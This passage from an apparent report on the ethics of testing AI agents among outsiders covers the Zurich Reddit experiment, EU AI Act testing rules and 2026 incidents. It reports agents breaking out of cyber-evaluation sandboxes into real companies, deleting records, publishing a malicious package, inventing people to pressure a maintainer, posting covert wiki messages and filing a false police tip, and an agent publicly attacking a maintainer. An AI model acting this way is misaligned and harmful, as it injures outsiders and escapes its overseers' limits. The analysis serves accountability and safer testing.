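404 Media also published the instructions for the model that profiled members. The instructions stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", and that the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. The researchers presumably added this false claim about consent so that the model would not refuse the task. Whatever their reason, they knew that the profiling needed consent to be acceptable.

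The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators complained to the university and waited for its answer before telling members on 26 April. The university had given the principal investigator a formal warning, but it defended publication, saying the project had yielded important insights and its risks were minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen, Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

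Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, then announced formal legal demands, and the company banned the remaining accounts. The researchers decided not to publish. The ethics committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. Swissinfo reported that Blonski, a data protection official, was concerned about the profiling and was considering whether to investigate the university or the individual researchers.

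The summary claims that forum members never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, and presents this as a warning about hidden botnets. But by the time the moderators published their list of accounts, Reddit had already removed roughly 20 of them for breaking its terms of service, and only 13 were still active.

### Could the researchers have asked?

The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The moderators replied that they often help researchers who approach them first, but would have turned down this study. They pointed to OpenAI, which had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum without contacting any members. That method is harmless, but it cannot show whether the original poster would have changed their mind.

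Researchers can, however, tell participants something about a study without telling them everything. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers at Yale and Columbia told participants at the start that they might encounter persuasive information, and obtained their consent before testing covert persuasion for two months. The persuasion had little effect on participants' political views. The settings are too different for this to refute Zurich's result, but the study shows that research on hidden persuasion can start with consent.

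*Outer Limits* (2026) offers a way to protect the forum as well. Participants browse the real Reddit site with altered software that shows them posts and comments written by the researchers. The software also intercepts participants' votes and replies, so none of them reach the community. Participants still believe they are taking part in an ordinary discussion, so the method relies on ethics review and a full explanation afterwards.

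Some researchers still run experiments without consent when the intervention is mild. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), human and bot accounts gave Reddit users awards, and their profiles said that this was their purpose. The team planned to inform people afterwards through a single public Reddit post, which most recipients will probably never see. Still, an unexpected award from a self-described bot imposes much less on a user than an account posing as a rape survivor.

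A commenter on Retraction Watch's article made another suggestion, based on an idea from the ethicist Sissela Bok. A government cannot publish its war plans, but citizens can decide in advance whether to allow secret war plans at all. Similarly, the Zurich team could have asked the forum's members whether they would accept some deceptive research over the coming year, without saying when. The members would probably have said no, but that is a poor reason not to ask them.

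Asking the moderators would have been simpler, but it is less clear that they can speak for 4 million users who did not elect them. The same doubt applies to the chiefs and advisory boards in gene-drive trials. This doubt matters less when moderators refuse, because the researchers can go elsewhere and members lose very little. Even if the moderators had agreed to let bots pose as abuse survivors, their permission would not have been enough.

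### Agents with email accounts

The Zurich bots followed a plan, but more recent agents can choose whom to contact, so a tester may not know who the bystanders are until they complain.

The AI Village is a public experiment in which several companies' models pursue goals together, each with its own computer and email account. On 25 December 2025 the organisers asked the agents to perform random acts of kindness. One agent, a Claude model, emailed a long thank-you note to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. Pike replied publicly with an obscenity and attacked the AI industry for wasting resources. Other well-known programmers got similar emails.

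The agents had already sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists during an earlier two-week period. The organisers reported that most of these emails contained errors or fabrications, and that most went to addresses the agents had made up, which meant that many intended recipients never received them.

Adam Binksmith, who runs the project, said that agents need to reach the outside world for anyone to learn how well they handle real tasks. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, but conceded that people had reacted more negatively than his team expected. The team told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email, and he wrote that they probably should have done so when the charity emails began. Time is a weak measure of the burden, however, since Pike was not complaining about the time he spent reading.

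A worse case followed in February 2026, when an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change that would have slightly sped up some of the code in matplotlib, a free library that scientists use to draw graphs. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the change because the project requires a human to take responsibility for each contribution and had set this easy task aside for newcomers. The agent then looked up his past work and published a blog post that named him, accused him of prejudice and speculated that he felt threatened. It later posted an apology.

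Shambaugh wrote that he could handle the attack himself but worried about what such a post could do to someone with more to hide. He had no way to find out who was responsible. The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously, called the project a social experiment and denied ordering the attack. The operator had given the agent a written personality with instructions to hold strong opinions and not back down, and had then supervised it very little.

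If the operator's account is true, the operator chose to run an agent among strangers without watching it, though nobody decided to harm Shambaugh. A Linux maintainer could at least complain to the University of Minnesota. At a minimum, anyone who tests an agent in public should attach a name and a working contact address to it, so that the people it bothers can get it stopped.

### Tests with willing hosts

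In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It set prices, ordered stock and chatted with customers, who were employees and knew it was an AI. It lost money, partly by selling metal cubes for less than it had paid. Its email tool appeared to reach wholesalers but sent messages only to Andon Labs. Its messages therefore reached only people who had agreed to receive them, which an instruction not to send email could not have guaranteed.

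A later version of the agent ran a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Reporters talked it into giving away nearly all its stock, including a games console, and it ended up more than $1,000 in the red. The reporters knew they were in a test and deliberately attacked the agent's weaknesses. This was useful because simulated customers tend to be too accommodating.

Hosts can agree to much riskier tests. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) let AI agents and ten human professionals search for security holes in a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines that staff and students were using. Even a routine scan can overload such a network, and a clumsy attack can destroy data.

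The university limited the test to 12 sections of its network, and its existing policy on security research banned destructive actions and protected those who followed it. A researcher watched every step each agent took and could end the session, while a member of the university's IT staff separately monitored the network. The researchers reported the vulnerabilities to IT staff and helped fix them. The best agent found nine real vulnerabilities and outperformed nine of the ten professionals, and no agent left the agreed sections.

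The university got a safer network in return for its risk, which is more than the florist or the r/ChangeMyView members were offered. The people whose files were on the machines still did not give permission. But the university is responsible for protecting those files and already hires people to test its defences, so allowing the test was close to an ordinary use of its authority. The supervision would be harder to repeat in larger tests, because one person can watch one agent for ten hours but not a thousand agents for a month.

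### Applying to join

Wikipedia has allowed bots to edit for about two decades, and its approval process resembles a staged release. On the English-language site, an operator who wants to run a bot describes the task in a public request, including how often the bot will edit. Volunteers in the Bot Approvals Group ask questions and check that other editors want the task done. They then usually allow a short trial, often around 50 edits, and inspect the results before approving the bot for that task alone. The bot has its own labelled account, its operator must answer complaints, and any administrator can block it if it malfunctions.

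Most of these bots do narrow, predictable jobs, such as repairing links. Fifty edits are good evidence of how a program will behave if it does the same thing each time, but much weaker evidence for an agent that might do something new later. The rest of the procedure suits agents well. Approval covers one task, somebody is responsible, and the community can stop the bot without asking its owner. Editors can also use a page's history to reverse a bot's edits, whereas nobody can reverse a sent email.

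Open-source projects have chosen different rules for AI-generated contributions. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned them in 2024. Fedora, another version, decided in 2025 to accept them if a person takes responsibility and discloses significant use of AI. LLVM, a set of tools for building software, requires a human to review AI-written work before submitting it and bars agents that act in its forums without human approval. The projects have to read whatever is submitted, so it is reasonable for them to decide what they will accept. Their rules work only if contributors are honest about using AI, and MJ Rathbun did not hide that it was an AI agent.

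### When the user agrees and the site does not

Banks have a harder case because the agents trying to reach them have a customer's permission. In October 2026, the brokerage Charles Schwab and the bank JPMorgan Chase said they were blocking outside agents from customers' accounts, though Schwab was blocking only tens of attempts a week. *After Muse Launch, U.S. Banks Are Saying Hell No to AI Agents* (McKay, 2026) reports that Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, was talking about Meta's agent Muse when he asked who would be liable if something went wrong, since neither the firm nor the client could control the agent.

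In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on a customer's behalf. Amazon accused the company of disguising its agent as an ordinary browser to get around Amazon's refusal to allow it. Perplexity argued that the agent acts for the user and should have the same rights. In March 2026 a federal judge in California found that Comet probably had the customers' permission but not Amazon's, and ordered Perplexity to keep it out of customers' accounts for the time being. An appeals court soon put the order on hold.

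In 2016 a US federal appeals court ruled against Power Ventures, a company that logged in to Facebook with its users' passwords and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The judges reasoned that the users' permission was not enough once Facebook had objected, just as a bank can throw out a man who arrives with a shotgun even if a friend has lent him the key to a safe deposit box.

Perplexity's argument is stronger than this comparison suggests, because most agents pose no comparable danger. A customer may send an assistant to the shops, and a blind customer does not ask a website's permission to use software that reads it aloud. Sites also have commercial reasons to refuse agents. Amazon earns money from advertisements that an agent will ignore, and Schwab encourages customers to use its own assistant, Charley. A refusal that mainly protects the site's income has less moral weight than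 one that protects other people, even if the law treats them alike.

Someone else may also have reason to object even when the user and the site both agree. In *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, Borges and Gill (2026) describe a personal agent called Liv that Borges built and added to nine group chats with his friends. One friend posted a photo of her baby and was hurt when Liv did not react. She had agreed to have Liv in the group, but nobody had explained to her that it could store the group's messages and pictures in a memory that belonged to Borges. Borges and Gill conclude that consent to an agent's presence does not cover its processing of what people say. Their evidence is one man's account of his own friends, backed by twelve interviews, but the distinction holds for any agent that reads a shared inbox or calendar.

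A customer can risk her own money and data, and a site can set rules that protect its other users, but neither can waive the privacy of a friend in the chat. For an agent already in everyday use, it may be fair to let customers override a site that refuses the agent only to protect its profits. A developer running a test has less excuse for overriding a refusal, since it chooses the sites and can write to them first.

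Schwab plans a compromise in which outside agents can connect through a channel the firm controls, where they can look up balances and do research but cannot move money. This would let the firm see which agents are present and cut one off without locking out the customer. The plan depends on agents using that channel, and Amazon complained that Comet had not identified itself.

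## AI tests that reached outsiders, 2026

Amazon and Schwab knew that agents were trying to get in. During 2026, however, three AI developers and a British government institute disclosed or admitted that agents they were running had broken into, lied to or bothered organisations that did not know a test was under way.

The break-ins happened during cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can attack computers. Developers run them before deciding how to release a model. A common exercise is "capture the flag", in which testers hide a piece of secret information on a machine in a made-up network and the agent must break in and find it. Each attempt at a task is called an evaluation run. Testers switch off the filters that normally block hacking so they can measure the most the model can do. This is safe only if the agent cannot reach anyone else's machines.

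### Companies

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the models had been attempting a benchmark of hacking ability and had taken the solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face's security team and its AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI's security team also noticed unusual activity, but Hugging Face was already containing the damage when the two companies got in touch. A week after the announcement, OpenAI added that its models had entered four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more during other tests.

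The announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs from its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. One was a company that happened to have the same name as a fictional target. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from the company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data.

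Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including the malware scanner of a security company the model had not targeted. The model then used credentials from the scanner to get further into the company's infrastructure. Separately, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

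In September, Anthropic disclosed a January break-in by a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had been unable to abort its task. It also said that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July search had missed the January break-in, so the company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and reported finding nothing else as serious.

Irregular, a security firm that builds tests for AI developers, had built the environments for all of these evaluations. It was also Meta's partner when the Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into another company and changed its internal systems. Mann first reported the incident in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) said that Meta's disclosure did not name the company. Security Affairs' *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing* reported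 that Irregular called the cause the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before.

### Volunteers

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

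In the worst of these cases, an agent targeted an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the agent tried to add malicious code to the project, looked up its maintainers, and invented several people to pressure one maintainer into accepting the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent people messages and files, some containing harmful code.

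The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in a secure environment, where it could do no damage. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. Much of that vigilance came from people who did not know about the test. The Linux maintainers had received a few patches under false names, whereas this maintainer faced a group of invented people, a deception that no researcher had planned.

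OpenAI's agents reached volunteers in a milder way when, during ordinary web searches, they began leaving messages for one another on public wikis, including a German one. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had appropriated the sites after outside researchers published the story, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, reported that the company had kept quiet about it for weeks. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that OpenAI knew about the activity even before the Hugging Face break-in, partly because visits from its network addresses came just before the wiki activity ended. This evidence is circumstantial but hard to explain otherwise.

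The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, then checked its own sites. It found edits by agents that it believes OpenAI ran, though none were on pages visible to general readers. It also found failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and heavy traffic that "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May, as Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reported. The agents had skipped Wikipedia's approval process for bots.

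### Public authorities

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where Claude submitted a form indicating that it might have information about one of the killings. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

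In other tests, an Anthropic model submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) describes them as incomplete. The department processed none of them. An official told Curi, Caputo and Fried that nobody had compromised its systems (*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026).

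The White House's AI task force called this "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Anthropic seems right about the outcome, since no visa officer or detective acted on the forms. But the tip might have had a larger effect if the site had not filed it as spam. The Philadelphia police replied that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators". Police officials also met the company's representatives, according to Rosenberg's *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

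### Who noticed, and when

| Outsider | Tester | Contact | Detection | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | By mid-July | Hugging Face detected and stopped it; OpenAI also noticed unusual activity | Hugging Face already knew |
| Three organisations | Anthropic, with Irregular | From April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 27 July; one still out of reach on 30 July |
| Outside systems in the fourth case | Anthropic, with Irregular | January | Anthropic, August | By 9 September |
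| Unnamed company | Meta, with Irregular | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; public disclosure on 5 August |
| GitHub and some of its users | AISI | 25–28 July | AISI, 28 July; a maintainer had spotted the malicious code | GitHub by 4 August |
| German wiki | OpenAI | Before the Hugging Face break-in, by Mowshowitz's account | Outside researchers; OpenAI apparently knew earlier | Public acknowledgement on 5 September |
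| Wikimedia Foundation | OpenAI, the foundation believes | Possibly May | The foundation's own investigation | The foundation published its findings on 5 October |
| State Department | Anthropic | One form in May, 19 in August | Anthropic, late September | 8 October |
| Philadelphia police | Anthropic | 18 July | Anthropic, apparently late September | 7 October |

Most of Anthropic's delay in notifying outsiders came before it noticed the problems. The earliest of the three break-ins it disclosed in July went unnoticed for about three months, but the company told the victims within three or four days of finding the break-ins. Anthropic took 81 days to tell Philadelphia's police about the false tip and more than four months to tell the State Department about the May form, but only a week or two of either delay came after it had found the problem. A promise to notify people quickly therefore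 does little good if nobody reads the transcripts.

The August visa forms are especially awkward because Anthropic had already found the July break-ins. Its review at that point covered only cybersecurity tests. Filling in web forms looked less dangerous than hacking, so it attracted less attention.

The people affected were also bad at detecting these incidents. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed the break-in. Hugging Face did notice, but it is a technology company with its own security team and AI agents. Unlike Rob Pike, who could complain about his unwanted email, a company that does not know someone has copied its database cannot complain.

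OpenAI's delay in disclosing the wiki incident is different because, if Mowshowitz is right, the company knew and chose not to say. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, noted that the EU code OpenAI had signed set no deadline for disclosing such an event, but the people who ran the wiki still had an interest in knowing.

### A failed boundary, a mistake and a decision

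OpenAI had tried to seal off its test, but the barrier failed because of a previously unknown weakness, which makes this the most forgivable of the causes. Still, the test prompted models to attack computer systems, with their usual refusals reduced, so OpenAI had good reason to expect them to probe the barrier too. A tester in that position needs live monitoring and a second barrier, as Harvard's gene-splicing laboratory had.

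In the cases involving Irregular, the internet connection was open by mistake. Anthropic had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access, and blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. An open connection is much easier to check for than an unknown flaw, and Anthropic acknowledged that either firm could have caught it. It wrote that it would approach the fixes as if it were solely responsible. That is a good approach, and Anthropic should take it with the victims too, so that a company whose records Claude deleted does not have to work out which firm was at fault.

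At first Anthropic also argued that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, because Claude appeared to mistake the real systems for part of the exercise. It withdrew this argument in September. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, with clearer evidence that the systems were real, and found that the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The open connection let the model reach those systems, but the model's recklessness also contributed to the harm. Anthropic is responsible for the break-in either way, since it both trained the model and arranged the test.

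AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet, mainly so that they could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or set up monitoring designed to watch the test in real time. A tester that deliberately gives agents internet access has the heaviest duty to justify the risk beforehand, because it knows they will go online, even if it does not expect what they do there.

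The Philadelphia tip and the messages on the wikis also came from agents that were meant to be online. Their tasks were harmless, which probably explains why nobody was watching closely. But a tester who picks web pages at random will eventually pick one where a false entry could hurt somebody.

Several incidents began with a task that did not work as intended. Anthropic's agents could not reach their fictional targets and went looking for others. Cross reports that the visa-form incident came after practice environments failed to load. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions left the agent with no apparent way to succeed within the rules. AISI warns against relying too heavily on this explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. Checking that a task can be solved still takes little effort and can protect outsiders.

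### Why nobody could have asked first

These testers had no list of people to ask, unlike the company with its mailing list of 1,000 small businesses. Anthropic could not have asked the owners of the 15 systems that ran the package for permission, because neither Anthropic nor the model had information about who they would be. Most of the hacking tests were also designed on the assumption that they would not reach outsiders.

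Blanket permission would not have solved the problem. A business could have signed a form accepting whatever any AI agent might do to it, but nobody could have told it what the risks were. Hugging Face could have waived only its own interests, not its users'. It would also be very odd for a maintainer to agree in advance to let strangers lie to him.

Testers who deliberately put an agent online have a weaker excuse. AISI could not have listed everyone its agents might contact, but it could have limited where they went. A developer testing how well an agent fills in government forms can ask an agency for a working copy of its website. The university that let AI agents attack its network agreed to a much riskier test.

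### What a tester owes afterwards

A chemical plant has to prevent leaks, but it does not ask everyone downwind to consent to one. If a leak happens anyway, people expect the plant to warn the neighbours, clean up and pay for the damage, whether or not the neighbours signed anything.

In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and water broke through disused mine shafts under the site and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not known about the shafts, but the House of Lords held him liable because he had brought the water there for his own purposes and it had escaped. Courts have since narrowed the rule, and it may never apply to software. But the reasoning fits Anthropic's position fairly well, because Anthropic hired a contractor, did not know about the gap, and ran the test for its own benefit. The cause of an escape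 affects how much blame a tester deserves, but it has much less effect on what the tester owes the people harmed.

The comparison is imperfect because a hack may give less warning than a leak. People know where the plant is and can often see or smell a leak, but an agent can reach a company from anywhere, and the company may not notice the hack. Telling those affected is therefore even more important than it is after a spill.

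**Containment.** On 31 August, Anthropic set out rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and said it follows them too. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) requires testers to block internet access by default and to verify the block before every evaluation. Testers must tell the agent what is off limits as an instruction, not as a claim about its surroundings. A monitor must end the run and alert a person if the agent goes outside these limits. AISI says good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries.

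AISI stopped every run within an hour of the first alert and told GitHub within about a week. GitHub then helped it notify the users the agents had contacted. A company often holds other people's information, as the one whose database was copied did. The tester may not know who those people are, so it has to give the company enough detail to notify them.

Warnings sent quickly are less accurate. Anthropic's July announcement missed the January break-in and did not mention the deleted records. It is still better to send an early warning and correct it later, because a company can change a stolen password without knowing exactly how the thief got it.

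AISI and GitHub removed what the agents had left behind. PyPI's security systems took down Claude's package. OpenAI worked with Hugging Face on the forensic investigation and notified the owners of the other services involved. Some harm can't be cleaned up, because nobody can prove that every copy of a leaked database is gone. Delay also adds work, since a company that learns in July of a break-in from April has three months of activity to check.

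Testers have done least on compensation. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security teams, and Anthropic offered its victims help with repairs, but neither company's announcement of the break-ins mentioned payment. The White House task force demanded "remediation services" for the affected organisations and any harmed Americans, but did not say what would happen to a company that refused. A non-profit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, according to Bot Mutiny. But Hugging Face's own chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration and argued that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety.

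Lawsuits work better for large losses than for small ones. The maintainer who spent an evening fending off fictitious colleagues is unlikely to hire a lawyer, so a tester that wants to treat him fairly will have to offer compensation before he asks for it.

After an industrial accident, people also expect an investigation that the company does not control. The National Transportation Safety Board did not need Uber's invitation to examine the crash in Tempe. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have each turned to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but voluntarily and on negotiated terms. Anthropic's agreement, which runs for an initial eight weeks, is generous in letting METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and hear confidential information from employees. An invited investigator can still miss evidence it isn't shown, and Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI left the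 wiki episode out of the material for METR and Redwood Research, the other group examining its models.

Members of Congress want more of the evidence made public. In a follow-up letter, Representative Casar's office objects that while Anthropic withholds the logs, nobody outside the company can check its claim that its normal safeguards would have prevented the break-ins. Anthropic has published the transcript of the PyPI attack but held back others to protect the organisations involved. That is a fair reason not to post everything online, but it doesn't justify withholding the material from an investigator who can protect the same names.

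### Realism or isolation

Isolating the AI is the older and simpler way to test a dangerous capability. Anthropic has run hacking evaluations since February 2025, most of them without an internet connection. A sealed network can include fictional companies, fake employees and planted passwords, and mistakes inside it harm nobody.

Some testers give agents internet access because isolation can make a model look weaker than it is. A human attacker can look things up and download tools. If an agent cannot, its score may understate what a criminal could do with the same model, and a government may then be too relaxed about its release. AISI gave this as its reason for allowing access and said that other testers commonly did the same. Irregular's business also depends on realism, since developers hire outside firms partly for more varied scenarios than they could build alone. In public, however,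 the firm has mostly called for closer cooperation across the industry (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*).

Isolating the network from real systems matters more in a realistic test than in a crude one. Test networks often include lifelike details, so a target's realism is not clear evidence that it is real. When Irregular's fictional company turned out to share a name with a real one, Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

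The incidents revealed behaviour that sealed tests had missed. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It later built a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A closed test could therefore have revealed much of the behaviour, had one like this been built earlier. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the simulation does not show whether they would have done the same to a real company.

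AISI has decided that testers must justify internet access each time, where previously it was the default for this kind of test. It is also building finer controls that let an agent use only some parts of the internet. This keeps much of the benefit of access, since an agent can download a tool without being able to message the person who wrote it. These controls are not guaranteed to work. OpenAI's test let its models do little more than install software packages, and they still got out of the test environment.

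Anthropic went further in October and cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This is probably right for hacking tests, but it is harder to sustain for agents built to use websites, because copies of sites go out of date and simulated people are too accommodating. If a developer never tries such an agent on a real site before release, its customers will run the first field test, with less monitoring and more strangers affected. It would be better to start with sites that agree to host tests, since the developer would at least know whom to contact when something went wrong.

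## Laws and official guidance on testing AI in the real world, 2024 to 2026

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, requires some developers to get people's informed consent before testing AI on them. Article 60 sets the conditions for testing outside the laboratory, and Article 61 lists what participants must be told before they consent. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox* dates the new testing rules to 2 August.

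### Which tests the Act covers

Most tests need no permission under the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a clause that exempts research, testing and development before an AI system or model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which Article 60 governs if the system is "high-risk".

The EU AI Act classes systems as high-risk mainly by their intended use. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment among the sensitive uses in Annex III. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to extend Article 60 to AI in some products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

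It also added Article 60a, which covers machinery, cars, aircraft and some other products. Each country can choose whether to allow real-world tests of these products. A country that does must first notify the European Commission of its rules, and the developer must agree a testing plan with the relevant authority. Most of Article 60's conditions carry over, including consent from participants, but not the requirement that people can reverse the AI's decisions. The omission is understandable because a crash can't be reversed, but it removes a safeguard from the tests in which a mistake could be hardest to repair.

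The Act's timetable leaves a loophole in its consent rules. Article 60 governs tests before a product's release, but the main requirements for finished high-risk products start only in December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and in August 2028 for products with their own safety rules. Until then, a company could avoid asking job applicants for consent to a trial by calling it a product launch. The later requirements would not apply to that software unless the company significantly changed its design after they began, although software meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Data protection law would still apply, but the applicants would lose the specific right to refuse the test.

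### Permission from an authority

A developer first writes a real-world testing plan, which covers the test's aims, methods, location, duration and monitoring, and the population involved. It submits the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products. The authority has to approve both the plan and the test. The EU AI Act's *Article 60* adds further conditions:

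| Matter | Condition |
|---|---|
| Duration | No longer than the test needs, and at most six months; the developer can add up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why |
| Registration | An entry in an official database under a unique number |
| Hosts | An organisation that will use the system, such as an employer, learns everything relevant to its decision and signs an agreement on who does what |
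| Supervision | Qualified people oversee the test; the authority can inspect it without warning |
| Reversibility | People can effectively reverse and disregard the AI's predictions, recommendations and decisions |
| Serious incidents | The developer reports them and limits the harm at once, or else suspends or ends the test |
| Damage | The developer is liable under existing EU and national law |

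If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved, except in countries whose law does not provide for tacit approval. This is the weakest part of the procedure, because a plan can be approved without anyone having examined it. The deadline does protect developers from the kind of wait that frustrated the SPICE engineers in Britain. A fairer version would allow tacit approval only for tests with small and reversible effects.

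The 2026 amendments also make it less clear who should read the plan. They put the AI Office, the EU's AI regulator, in sole charge of many systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, but Article 60 still refers to the national authority.

Under Article 71, only officials can read a test's entry in the database unless the developer agrees to make it public. Without that agreement, someone who suspects she has encountered a test cannot look it up.

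### What participants must learn

The EU AI Act's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* (2024) requires the developer to tell participants the nature and aims of the test, how long they will take part, and any inconvenience the test may cause. The developer must also tell them that they can refuse or leave at any time, without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and how to ask for the AI's decisions to be reversed. Participants must receive the test's registration number, contact details and a dated copy of their consent.

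A participant who withdraws from a test can demand the immediate and permanent deletion of her personal data, but withdrawing does not undo what the tester has already done. Under *Recital 141*, in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, consent to take part in a test is separate from consent to the use of personal data, so a developer may need to ask for both.

### Why bystanders have no right to refuse

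These rights belong to the "subjects" of a test. An annotated copy of the EU AI Act's *Article 60 Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions* gives the Act's definition of a subject as "a natural person who participates in testing in real-world conditions". Informed consent is a subject's willingness to participate, so the developer does not have to ask bystanders, who do not participate. A company cannot be a subject because it is not a natural person.

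A trial of a driverless car under Article 60a would require consent from the passengers but not from pedestrians. The Act relies on the authority to protect pedestrians, which is sensible on a busy street. But Article 60 does not require the authority to consult them, nor does it require the developer to warn them that a test is under way.

An exception for law enforcement complicates the definition. The police may test a system without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, but neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the subjects, and the police must delete the subjects' data afterwards. This exception makes sense only if a person can be a subject without knowing about the test. "Participates" may therefore cover anyone the system assesses, such as a passer-by whose face it scans. Even this reading would exclude people the test affects in other ways, such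 as a driver stuck behind a stalled car.

The ban on negative effects is strict. London's facial recognition trials, in which officers surrounded a schoolboy after a false match, would plainly have broken it. An arrest after a correct match would probably break it too, because an arrest is a negative effect on the person even when the police have good reason to make it. Under this exception, the police could therefore measure how often the software recognises a face, but could hardly test whether it helps officers on the street.

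### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose a developer has an agent that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. An employer with 20 vacancies and 500 applicants agrees to host a test. Annex III lists employment, so Article 60 applies. The developer submits its plan, registers the test, signs an agreement with the employer and asks all 500 applicants for consent.

An applicant who wants the job has a reason to agree to whatever the employer asks. The Act requires that consent be free and that refusal carry no penalty, so the employer needs a separate, equally good process for applicants who refuse. If 50 refuse, a person has to read those 50 applications with the same care, and whoever makes the final choice should preferably not know who refused.

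The need to keep decisions reversible also limits the test. The employer can ignore a ranking until it makes an offer, but once 20 people have signed contracts, it cannot easily hire someone the agent wrongly ranked 21st. The safest design is to let human recruiters choose as usual and compare the agent's ranking with their choices afterwards. The developer would still learn how often the two disagree, but not how well the people the agent chose would have done in the job.

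Even a careful test would affect people who had not agreed to take part. If the agent's rankings counted, an applicant who refused to be judged by the agent could still lose the job because it had overrated a rival who agreed. The agent would also write to former managers for references without giving them a chance to refuse to take part.

### An agent that sends emails

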